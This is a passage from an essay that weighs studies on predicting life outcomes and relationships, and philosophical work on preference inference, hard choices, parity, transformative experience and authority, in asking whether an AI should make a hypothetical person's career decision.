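The best-known test of this was discouraging. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the data from each child's birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job.

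The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the team's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the data the teams learned from. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and a team that predicts the average for everybody scores 0. The best score for grades was 0.19. Since $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.9$, the typical error was 90 per cent as large as if the team had predicted the average for every child. The best score for material hardship was similar, and the best scores for the other four outcomes were close to zero. The winning models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark that used four facts about each family.

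*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores like these, near zero, are hard to compare when some outcomes are much rarer than others. Only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been through an eviction, compared with 21 per cent for a lost job. But a better technique would probably not have made the predictions much more accurate, because the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing some important variables.

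Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went looking for what was missing. They interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, and deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. They also split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E(Y \mid X))^2\big]$$

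$X$ is all the recorded data about a child, $Y$ is the child's actual grade average, and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much $Y$ varies among children with identical records. No method can reduce it without changing the data recorded or the outcome predicted. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the true mean of $Y$ for children with those records, which a better method or more cases could reduce.

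The interviews revealed reasons why the first term might be large. A girl the researchers call Bella was doing well when the last of the teams' data was collected. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for Charles, but he got 1.75. He was attending an online school from the basement at the time, and often played video games there. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers. Someone whose relationship was merely cool could have chosen the same answer, but Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

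A cause for bad grades is easy to find afterwards, and these families might have had an equally convincing story if the grades had been good. Still, the examples suggest that prediction was limited partly by missing data and partly by later events that earlier data could not predict. Weekly conversations with Hennessey would have given a system the information about her mother, but nothing in Bella's records at nine could have shown that her father was going to die. Collecting more data about each child also makes it harder to find children who are alike. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and only 2,121 children whose grades they could learn from. Even if every piece were a yes or a no, there would be $2^{12942}$ possible combinations of answers, so hardly any two children would match.

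### Have newer models done better?

One way round this is to use data from a whole country. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) draws on Danish registers that record jobs, pay, addresses and hospital visits day by day. Its model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The model used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict who would die in the next four years, among about 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11 per cent better than the comparison models, such as life tables and simpler neural networks. Some people it predicted would survive died in accidents or of a brain tumour.

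The researchers also had it predict how 9,794 people would answer four personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better than a simpler network on all four, but the difference was clear on only two.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used data from far fewer people, about 65,000 members of a German household survey. They started with a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how apprenticeships, jobs and marriages tend to fit together, and trained it further on the survey data. They then gave it part of a person's life history and had it predict what happened next. The table compares their model with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and with logistic regression, a simpler method.

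| | LifeSentence | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next event correct | 61.6% | 58.2% | 52.9% |
| Next event and age both correct | 35.3% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Average error in age, when the event was correct | 1.15 years | 1.78 years | 2.22 years |

According to the abstract, LifeSentence is three times better at predicting the event and its timing together, but its score of 35.3 is only about 2.4 times 15.0. Most of the gain is in timing. In predicting which event comes next, LifeSentence beats XGBoost by only 3.4 percentage points, and some events are easy to guess. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it. All the models' predictions were worse for people between the ages of 20 and 30, when people make many of the decisions they would most like help with.

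Both the method and the data therefore affect accuracy, and the scores from 2020 shouldn't be treated as a permanent ceiling, especially for a system that talks to someone daily and forecasts next month instead of six years ahead. But higher scores would still leave a gap in the evidence, because each study compares a forecast with the life somebody went on to have. Ana needs two forecasts, one for each job, and she will live only one of those lives, so only one forecast can be checked. The system can compare people who stayed with people who left, but the two groups probably differed from the start. For example, those who left may have had healthier parents. For this reason, Savcisens and colleagues offer the patterns they found as a starting point for research on causes. Even two correct forecasts might not settle Ana's choice if living abroad changed what she wanted.

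### Love and the questionnaire

Cowen expected dating programs to steer people into better marriages, and psychologists have tested part of that idea. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel studied 350 students who filled in a long questionnaire about their traits and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each went on four-minute dates with about twelve people. A machine-learning model used the questionnaires to predict three things:

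- how much someone liked their dates in general, where it explained 4 to 18 per cent of the variation;
- how much their dates liked them, where it explained 7 to 27 per cent;
- how much one person liked another in particular, over and above both of those, where it explained nothing.

The last is what people pay a matching service for. It was also the largest source of variation, so there was plenty to predict. The study covers only first impressions among students, and a system with access to their messages might do better than one with only their questionnaires.

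It is easier to tell how happy an existing couple is. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined data from 43 studies covering 11,196 couples. People's reports about their relationship, such as how appreciative they felt, explained up to 45 per cent of the variation in their satisfaction at the time, and up to 18 per cent of the variation at the end of the studies, which lasted 14 months on average. Whether their satisfaction would rise or fall during the studies was largely unpredictable.

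Even the 45 per cent may overstate how well the model predicts. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, found that a single general factor accounts for most of the variance across 34 common measures of relationships. Someone who reports that her partner appreciates her may therefore already be reporting that she is satisfied.

Once Joel and colleagues had a person's own account of the relationship, the partner's account didn't improve their predictions of that person's satisfaction. This doesn't fit well with the idea that other people can see our happiness better than we can, though the comparison favours self-reports because satisfaction is something people report. But some evidence points the other way. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, measured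 how the emotions of 101 couples changed during two conversations. Patterns in the pleasant conversation, but not the unpleasant one, helped predict which couples would separate within two years. Only 17 couples separated, so this is tentative, but a machine might notice such patterns before the couple did.

### What do Ana's delays mean?

Suppose someone built a system that knew exactly what Ana would do in any situation. It still might not know what she wants.

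Say Ana has the laboratory's offer but needs a visa, and she has put off the application every day for a month. At least three things could explain the delay.

| | What she wants | How she is deciding | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers home | To stay | Sensibly, though she hasn't admitted it | Turning down the offer |
| She is afraid | To go | Fear wins whenever she opens the form | Encouragement |
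| She is drifting | She hasn't settled it | She does whatever is easiest that day | Time to think |

The form stays blank in every case. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, mistakes included. Together these produce her policy $\pi$, what she does in each situation:

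$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. Ana's behaviour is consistent with her wanting above all to be an astronaut and having a decision process that makes her put off visa forms no matter what she wants.

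Nobody would believe that, but according to the paper, preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did, three absurd explanations are among the simplest: Ana wants nothing and just behaves as she does, she wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds perfectly, or she wants the exact opposite and fails perfectly. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to describe how strong her fear is and when it affects her.

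Every realistic account also has a mirror image. Let $-R$ be the reward function that turns everything she wants into something she wants to avoid, and let $-p$ be the planner that reverses any reward function before applying $p$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

So an Ana who wants to stay and usually does what she wants behaves exactly like an Ana who wants to go and usually does what she wants least. The two descriptions are about equally long, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one. More observation wouldn't help either, because the argument already assumes that the system knows everything she would do.

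### What do the extra assumptions add?

The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people make decisions, and nobody does that. We guess what other people want all the time, and our guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

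A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$, $V(a)$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the mirror image, in which Ana usually does what she wants least.

It handles repeated mistakes badly, though. Suppose that Ana would postpone the form on 80 per cent of days if she preferred to stay home, and on 20 per cent if she preferred to go. If the system treats each day as a separate choice, every postponement multiplies the odds that she prefers home by four, and ten postponements multiply them by $4^{10}$, or more than a million. But if a single fear lies behind all ten delays, they are hardly better evidence than one. The system could allow for fear, as researchers have allowed for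 short-sighted planning, but somebody would first have to decide that Ana's fear is a source of error and not one of the things she cares about. That seems right if she is afraid of an interview in a foreign language, but wrong if she is afraid that her father will die while she is away.

A friend might test what Ana wants by offering to fill in the form with her. If Ana then applies, she may have wanted to go and only needed help, or she may have preferred to stay home and given in to her friend. We can learn what she wanted from this test only if we assume that the offer removed an obstacle and didn't put pressure on her.

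We could ask Ana. If she says, "I want to go, I'm just scared," that is good evidence, and in ordinary life it would often be enough. But her answer is also behavior, and we give it more weight than the blank form because we assume she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Ana might tell her professor that she is scared and tell her mother that she never really wanted to go.

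These assumptions can still be reasonable, and an adviser who made none would be useless, but they can include a view about ends. If a designer assumes that talented people want careers and that family ties hold them back, the system will interpret a month of delays as fear. If the designer assumes that people want to be near their ageing parents, it will interpret the same month as a preference for home. A language model would learn such assumptions from what people have written, and people disagree about daughters who move away from their parents. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

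If Ana is drifting, no assumption will help the system find what she prefers, because she has no settled preference. The system could still know her better than she knows herself if she wrongly believed she had one.

### Predicting a decision and making it

Even if the system gives a 95 per cent chance that Ana will stay, and its forecasts of this kind are nearly always right, she still has to decide what to do.

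The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two attitudes that people can take to their own future actions. Ana can look at the evidence about herself, as an observer would, and conclude that she will probably stay. Or she can consider the reasons for staying and make up her mind. The system's forecast helps her predict what she will do. If she used it in place of considering the reasons, she would be treating her own decision as something to predict rather than something she has to make.

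Isaac Levi went further and argued that a person can't coherently deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out and questions an argument for this that Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both make, based on betting. We can often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it. But Ana's willingness to take a bet that pays her if she stays doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to stay, because it depends on how much she would gain and how much she already wants to stay. If she hardly minds which job she takes, she can accept the bet and then stay to collect the money. If she badly wants to go, she will refuse at almost any odds. So if probabilities have to correspond to betting rates, Ana can't assign one to her own choice while she is making it.

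Levi stood by this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a later reply to Rabinowicz. Alan Hájek rejects it in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he answers the betting argument and several others and suggests uses for such probabilities. Ana does seem able to have such a probability. If her landlord asks how likely she is to renew her lease, "probably, but I'm still thinking" is a sensible answer. The trouble with the bet may show only that betting is a bad way to measure this belief. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) accepts some of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he missed the most plausible version of the view he attacks.

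The argument about AI doesn't depend on how this debate is settled. Even if Hájek is right and Ana can believe that she will probably stay, that belief isn't a reason to stay. The forecast would be equally accurate whether she was likely to stay because she loves her parents or because she is afraid of the visa interview. If she stays because the system predicted it, she makes the prediction come true, but that doesn't make it good advice.

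Telling Ana the forecast can also change what she does. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in how the agent decides. For example, if Ana did the opposite of whatever the system announced, the system might still write a correct forecast in a sealed envelope, but any forecast it told her would be wrong.

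This matters even if the real Ana isn't contrary. Suppose the system tells her, correctly, that people who delay as long as she has almost never go. She might feel relieved and write to the laboratory to turn down the post. Or she might fill in the form that evening, because she realises she was about to give up the research without ever deciding to.

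## What if neither option is better, or the choice changes the chooser?

Ana may be drifting because neither job is better for her. In that case, even a system that knew everything about her and both jobs couldn't identify a best choice. Or one job may be better by her current values, but taking either job would change those values. It would then be unclear whether her current values or her later ones should be used to judge the choice.

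### A raise that doesn't settle it

Suppose Ana has thought for weeks and doesn't find either job better. She might conclude that they are equally good and toss a coin. Then the laboratory offers her another $500 a year. The offer has improved, but she is as torn as before.

1. Neither staying nor going is better.
2. Going with the extra $500 is better than going without it.
3. Going with the extra $500 is still not better than staying.
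4. If staying and going had been equally good, anything better than going would also be better than staying, including going with the extra $500.
5. So staying and going were not equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument. Kozlovski's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) uses nearly the same case, with a $500 raise for someone choosing between accountancy and music. A weighted sum can't produce this pattern, because if two jobs had equal totals, raising one salary by a dollar would break the tie.

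The third step is the easiest to doubt. Perhaps the jobs really were equal, the $500 made one better, and Ana just can't judge them finely enough to notice. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes a reply from the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is how good each tastes to her. Neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie with cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. She can hardly be wrong about how they taste to her, so ignorance doesn't explain why she is torn.

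Ana hasn't tried either job, though. In *Making hard choices*, an interview New Philosopher put online in October 2026, Chang extends the point to careers. She imagines a god "or AI" that knows every detail of someone's life as a lumberjack and as a journalist, and says that even this god would find the choice hard. That claim is the point in dispute, and the dessert example supports it only by analogy. Some of Ana's hesitation is surely ignorance, which an AI could reduce, but some would probably remain because facts about the two jobs don't settle her weights.

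### Incommensurable, on a par, or just vague?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. He took this to mean that they can't be compared. Reason can rule out Ana's worse options, but it can't decide between the ones that are left, so she simply chooses.

Chang uses the word more narrowly, for options that share no unit of measurement. Such options can still have an obvious ranking. As Goodman notes, there is no unit for the enjoyment of watching television and of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them. Chang thinks Ana's jobs can be compared too, although neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation parity and says such options are "on a par".

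Chang argued for comparability in a 2002 paper, and we can adapt her argument to Ana. A research post could be so dull and badly paid that it is clearly worse than the nursing job. We could then improve it slightly, in one respect at a time, until it becomes the post Ana was offered. The two jobs were comparable at the start, and it seems odd that one small improvement could make them incomparable, so they must still be comparable at the end. The argument resembles a famous bad one, in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, so a single grain is still a heap. Chang needs to explain why reasoning by small steps works in her argument but not in that one.

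The resemblance also suggests a different explanation. The philosopher John Broome argues that the phrase "better than" is vague, as "heap" is. Going would clearly be better if the laboratory raised its offer enough, and staying would clearly be better if it cut the offer enough. For a range of salaries in between, Broome holds that "going is better" is neither true nor false.

Suppose instead that in this range it is simply false that either job is better. The range presumably has blurry edges, so near its top there will be salaries at which it is false that staying is better, but not quite false that going is. Broome thinks this difference would make going better, so those salaries wouldn't be in a blurry area. The range would then need perfectly sharp edges, and it is hard to believe that a single extra dollar would end Ana's dilemma. He concludes that the whole range is vague. Other philosophers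 reject the step from "not quite false" to "better".

Broome's view does away with Chang's fourth relation, but it doesn't give AI a best answer to find. If the phrase is vague, somebody can make it more precise, as a law does when it fixes the age at which a child becomes an adult, but nobody can discover the right age by thinking harder. To restore a best answer, a defender of Premise 3 needs the more radical view that one job is always better, or the two are exactly equal, even when people can't tell. If that view is true, a more intelligent system might be able to tell. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the view as a minority position and rejects it.

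### Does parity set a hard limit on AI?

Goodman argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which turns everything good and bad about an outcome into one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Ana's jobs are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, a single number for each job can't represent how they compare. Goodman concludes that solving intelligence would not solve hard choices, by which he means choices between options on a par.

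Goodman also draws a conclusion about systems that learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a person's reward function can't be inferred from behaviour without extra assumptions. Goodman thinks there may be no such function to infer, because a rational person's preferences can be unsettled until she chooses. He cites psychologists who found that people often construct preferences while answering a question, and that their answers differ systematically depending on whether they are asked to choose between things or to price them. This is good evidence that some preferences don't exist until people are asked. It is weaker evidence for his claim that inconsistency is "a mark of agency", because someone whose preference flips with the wording of a question seems more suggestible than self-governing.

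Chang (2021) makes a similar diagnosis but is more hopeful about the engineering. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, a New Statesman essay, she says AI designers make three mistakes about values. They treat values as quantities, although the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding your newborn don't fit on one scale. They leave out parity. And they assume values are already there to be found, although people partly create them by choosing. Ideally, she writes, computer scientists and philosophers would design systems without these mistakes, and people could then safely hand many decisions to those systems. If that fails, she would keep AI as an enhanced calculator that makes none of our decisions.

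The blogger Stephen Downes objects that AI doesn't assume there are only two possibilities, and that deep learning systems weigh many complex ones. That is true of how they reach an output, but a system that weighs a thousand considerations and then gives each job a score still can't represent the jobs as on a par.

A better reply is that software doesn't have to use a single score. One existing method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It would keep both of Ana's jobs, but also a job that scored 0 for family, 0 for work and 8 for pay, because neither of the others pays as well. As Wang says, such a method can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy choice between very different things.

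Wang therefore sketches another design, in which a system holds several reasonable sets of weights and recommends an option only if it scores highest under every set. Ana's earlier job scores can illustrate this if the weight on pay stays at 0.2, any weight on family from 0.32 to 0.40 is reasonable, and the rest goes to work. The table shows both ends of that range. The small raise lifts the pay score of the post abroad from 7 to 7.5, and the large one lifts it to 10.

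| Weight on family | Staying | Going | Going, small raise | Going, large raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 6.28 | 6.68 | 6.78 | 7.28 |
| 0.40 | 6.60 | 6.20 | 6.30 | 6.80 |

The two rows give different answers for the original offer, so the system reports a hard choice. They still differ after the small raise, just as Ana is still torn. After the large raise, both rank going higher. This ordinary arithmetic reproduces the pattern that a single score couldn't. Wang offers the design as a concept and hasn't tested it, but it shows that Goodman's limit applies to systems with one objective function, not to all software. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the range in this example has the exact boundaries that Broome found hard to believe.

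Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for leaving out language models, since an advanced model will readily agree that a choice is hard and explain which option is better in which respect. Wang doubts that this amounts to facing the choice, because the model has no stake in it. It also isn't clear that a model can tell parity from a tie or from missing information, which people rarely distinguish in what they write. But a model doesn't need a stake in the choice to advise someone. If it correctly told Ana that more research wouldn't settle the matter, she could stop reading about rents abroad.

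Chang is now trying to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project with simplified models, in which software flags a hard choice and hands it back to people, such as a hiring committee. The team is also prototyping a language-model app that takes someone through the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they could commit to. Handing the choice back isn't always practical. Wang points out that a driverless car can't stop to consult its passenger about every difficult trade-off. Ana has until the laboratory's deadline to decide, so handing the choice back to her causes little difficulty.

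### If neither is better, why not let the machine pick?

Someone could argue that this is a reason to let a machine choose. If neither job is better, Ana gets a job no worse than the other whichever one the machine picks, so she loses nothing and saves weeks of worry.

This is a reasonable case for convenience, but it doesn't show that AI would choose better. When no option is better, the AI's greater skill can't improve the choice, and flipping a coin would be just as convenient for Ana.

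It also fails when there is more than one choice to make. Say Ana has accepted the post abroad with the extra $500. A machine switches her to the nursing job, which is no worse. Later it switches her back to the post abroad, which is still no worse than the nursing job even though the laboratory has since withdrawn the raise. Neither switch was a mistake by itself, yet she has ended up with the job she started with and $500 less. A well-designed system could avoid this by keeping track of what she had given up, so it would have to consider her choices together.

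A machine's choices may also lean in one direction. A fair coin would send about half of the people in Ana's position abroad, but a system that gives pay slightly more weight than family would send all of them. If it made twenty such choices for Ana, each defensible, she could end up with the best-paid option every time without ever having decided that money mattered most. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on that distortion at scale is a kind of misalignment.

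Chang's main answer is that Ana would lose something even if the machine picked fairly. Chang distinguishes reasons that the world gives us from reasons that we create. The given reasons include the salary and the parents' health, and in a hard choice they don't favour either option. Ana can then commit herself to one, such as staying to look after her parents. According to Chang, her commitment is a new reason to stay, so staying becomes what she has most reason to do. A machine can't create this reason for her, because it consists in her own commitment.

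In *how to think rationally*, the journalist who interviewed Chang for the German newspaper Tagesspiegel calls this a "decision-making magic wand", because whatever people choose becomes what they should have chosen. But on Chang's account, commitments create reasons of this kind only when the given reasons leave the options on a par, so Ana can't make a terrible job the right one by committing to it. It is also debatable whether her commitment gives her a reason or only a firm intention. If she woke up the next morning committed to the laboratory instead, it would be odd to say that the balance of reasons had reversed overnight.

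Even if Chang's account of commitment is right, it may not rule out letting the machine pick first. Ana could let it choose the nursing job and then commit to that job. Chang's own history suggests that this can work. In the New Philosopher interview, she says that she went to law school out of fear, because it was the safest option, and that drifting into law put her in a position to commit to philosophy. According to the show notes for her podcast with Then Do Better, it is fine for people who can't yet commit to drift and try an option out. If Ana may drift into a job because it is the safest, it seems she may also drift into one because a machine suggested it.

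Chang can answer that this is fine as a stage but bad as a way of life. When the Cherwell interviewer suggested that a machine would go wrong only in the hard cases, she replied, "Think of your parents." Loving parents may have a clear picture of the career, city and spouse their child should choose, and none of these need be bad. But a child who followed them every time would become the version of themselves their parents wanted. Kozlovski compares us to detectives in most decisions, where we look for the right answer, and to authors in hard choices, where there isn't one and we write the next line of our own story. He thinks someone who delegates these hard choices gives up the power to shape who they are.

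This is persuasive about careers but less so about desserts. Chang claims in *Human in the Loop!* that the fact that two options are on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin between them, although saving time might. Wang disagrees, and thinks a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Few people want authorship of choices as small as which ice cream to eat. If authorship is what is at stake, it matters most in choices that affect who someone becomes, and a person could let a machine make the rest.

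Some people might even prefer not to make such a choice themselves. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome machine decisions that leave nobody fully responsible. If Ana's father died while she was abroad, she might find it easier to bear had a machine made the decision to go. But she would still have decided to let the machine decide, and she might blame herself for that instead.

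### When Ana can't know what she is choosing

So far Ana's values have stayed the same while she chooses. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks what happens when a choice changes the chooser's values. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire permanently. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that it is wonderful, that they now like the taste of blood, and that you can't understand it until you try.

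Becoming a vampire would teach you something you could learn only by doing it, as tasting an unfamiliar fruit does. It would also change what you want. These two effects can occur separately, but Paul calls an experience transformative only if it has both. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have such an experience. Paul's serious example is having a first child.

The standard theory of rational choice tells people to pick the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

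$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is its probability if the person does $a$, and $U(o)$ is how much the person values it. The theory is designed to deal with uncertainty about the future, which affects $P$. Paul's problem is with $U$. If you are trying to evaluate what being a parent is like for you, and you can't know that, you have no value to put in the formula. If parenthood will also change your values, you may have two values for the same outcome, one from before and one from after.

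Ana's choice is less extreme than choosing whether to become a vampire, since she has met researchers and presumably worked long shifts. But she hasn't spent ten years working on one scientific problem or watched her parents decline day by day, and either experience could change her.

### Asking thousands of people who have done it

An AI seems well suited to help with this because it could draw on reports from people who were like Ana before they moved abroad. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines a career app that shows what percentage of people like the user succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers.

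Other people's reports answer part of Paul's problem. You can reasonably take a medicine without knowing how it will feel if nearly everyone like you says it helped. Paul accepts that people can learn from such reports, but she thinks that someone who chooses a life only because of them has set aside her own view of what living it would be like. Many people might be happy to do that for a good forecast.

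These reports are hard to use as evidence, however, because the people who left probably already differed from those who stayed. The economist Steven Levitt's experiment, in which people tossed a coin over major decisions, reduces this problem, but he too had to ask people how they felt after the change. Choosing something can itself make people like it more, and Goodman cites a study that found this effect even in infants.

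Suppose a system has corrected for all of this and finds that 90 per cent of people like Ana who went are glad they went, and 90 per cent of those who stayed are glad they stayed. Both could easily be true. The leavers have come to care more about research and the stayers more about family, so each group judges its life by values it acquired by living that way. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle which group Ana should listen to.

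### Whose values should count?

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit defined a big decision as one that changes the person who makes it, can't be undone, is made knowingly, and leaves a rejected option that continues to matter to them. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had after becoming parents. Eventually he had a child and did become boring in just that way, but he was happy and saw nothing wrong with a change he would once have called a disaster. She argued that we can't assess such a decision the way we assess ordinary ones, because there is no single set of preferences to judge it by.

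Here are some invented ratings for Ana, out of 10.

| | Ana now | Ana after ten years abroad | Ana after ten years at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Staying | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose an AI could fill in the whole table without error. If it uses the first column, it will recommend staying. The obvious reason to use Ana's present values is that she is the one deciding. But anyone who always followed their present values would turn down every change they couldn't appreciate now. By that rule, a teenager who finds old people's conversation tedious would be right to make sure they never came to enjoy it.

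A system might instead compare how satisfied Ana would be with each life after living it. In this table, both lives score 8. The bigger problem is that this rule favours whatever life most reliably produces people who approve of it, whether because the life is good or because they have stopped wanting anything else. If a third job would turn Ana into someone who rated it 10 and no longer thought about her parents, a system following the rule would recommend that job, and she could reasonably be horrified.

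Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise in which a person combines the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. If Ana gave half the weight to her present self and half to the self she would become, going would score 6.5 and staying 7. Staying would also win if she counted only her present self's values, but in other cases the better option would depend on the weights. Ana, who already didn't know how much weight to give family and work, would also have to decide how much to give her future selves.

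Sometimes a person's present and future values agree. A gambler who wants to quit will probably be glad of it both now and in ten years, so a system that predicted this would give him good advice by either set of values. Present values can also include views about change itself. Ana might not mind becoming more absorbed in research than she can now imagine, but hate the thought of becoming someone who forgets to ring home. An AI could tell her how often people in that laboratory drifted away from their families, which would help her even though she can't yet judge the life as a whole.

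Paul suggests that people facing these decisions should instead ask whether they want to find out who they would become. Ana can answer that question with her present values. But wanting to discover what she would be like abroad is a preference for novelty, and her parents might not think it should settle the matter.

### Learning to care about something

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that this picture overstates the importance of the moment of decision, because people rarely acquire a new value all at once. A student who enrols in a music appreciation class doesn't yet love the music, but she dimly senses that something in it is worth loving. She listens to pieces that bore her, notices when she has missed something, and tries again. Callard calls this aspiration, the work of coming to care about something that one can't yet fully appreciate.

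An aspirant's reasons are odd because she admits they are inadequate. If someone asks the student why she is taking the class, "for the credits" would leave out the point, and "because I love Mahler" isn't true yet. Her best reason is one she will understand only if she succeeds. Callard therefore gives the later self a kind of priority, because the earlier self measures her progress against it. This differs from counting a future self's satisfaction, because the student is trying to see something more clearly and could find that she was wrong about it.

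Ana could approach research in this way. She could spend a summer in a laboratory, read papers that she only half follows, and notice whether she starts thinking about the problems on the train home. She could also learn something about looking after her parents by doing more of it. An AI would be a good tutor for much of this, since it could choose papers at the right level and answer questions at midnight. But it couldn't come to care on her behalf, just as it couldn't learn to love Mahler for the student.

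Callard's account doesn't distinguish learning from indoctrination, which matters when the tutor is persuasive. Someone who gradually comes to share a cult's values may also have begun with a dim sense of something worth having, and may also look back with gratitude. To tell the two apart, we have to ask whether what she came to care about was worth caring about, and whether she could have found out if it wasn't. If an AI chose every paper Ana read that summer, she would have some reason to read a few it hadn't recommended.

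## If an AI would choose better, should it be the one to choose?

Suppose that in some of Ana's choices one option really is better, and that an AI would pick it more often than she would. To conclude that she should hand those choices over, we also need Premise 4, the premise that if something else is better than you at a task that matters to you, you should let it do the task. Sam Altman's unease about people living by ChatGPT's instructions was unease about this premise.

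An AI that is better at a task isn't always the one that should do it. Software can fill in a crossword faster than Ana can, but she has no reason to let it, because she wants to do the solving herself. She does have a reason to let a surgeon take out her appendix. Choosing how to live could be like either case, and the answer may differ from one choice to the next.

### The case for following someone better

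Joseph Raz, who thought that options like Ana's two jobs can't be compared, also developed the best-known account of when one person ought to follow another. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. He calls his answer the service conception, because on his view an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) sets out three conditions for authority over someone like Ana:

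- She would do better at acting on the reasons she already has by following the authority than by relying on herself.
- In this matter, acting correctly on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- The authority bases what it tells her on its own assessment of those same reasons.

A good tax adviser meets all three. An adviser who recommends whichever fund pays him the highest commission does not, because he isn't working from Ana's reasons. An AI system would fail in the same way if its developers had trained it to keep her talking, or if it weighed family against work the way most people would rather than the way she does.

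Raz also thinks that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces most of Ana's own reasons for and against the action, so she shouldn't weigh it against them. Simple arithmetic supports this servile-sounding view. Say she faces 100 choices between two options, one of which is better each time. Alone she picks the better one 70 times, and the system picks it 90 times. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she makes the same choices as she would alone and gets 70. To get 90, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Overruling it only in the ten disagreements where she feels surest helps if she is right in more than half of them. If she is right in four, she ends up with 88.

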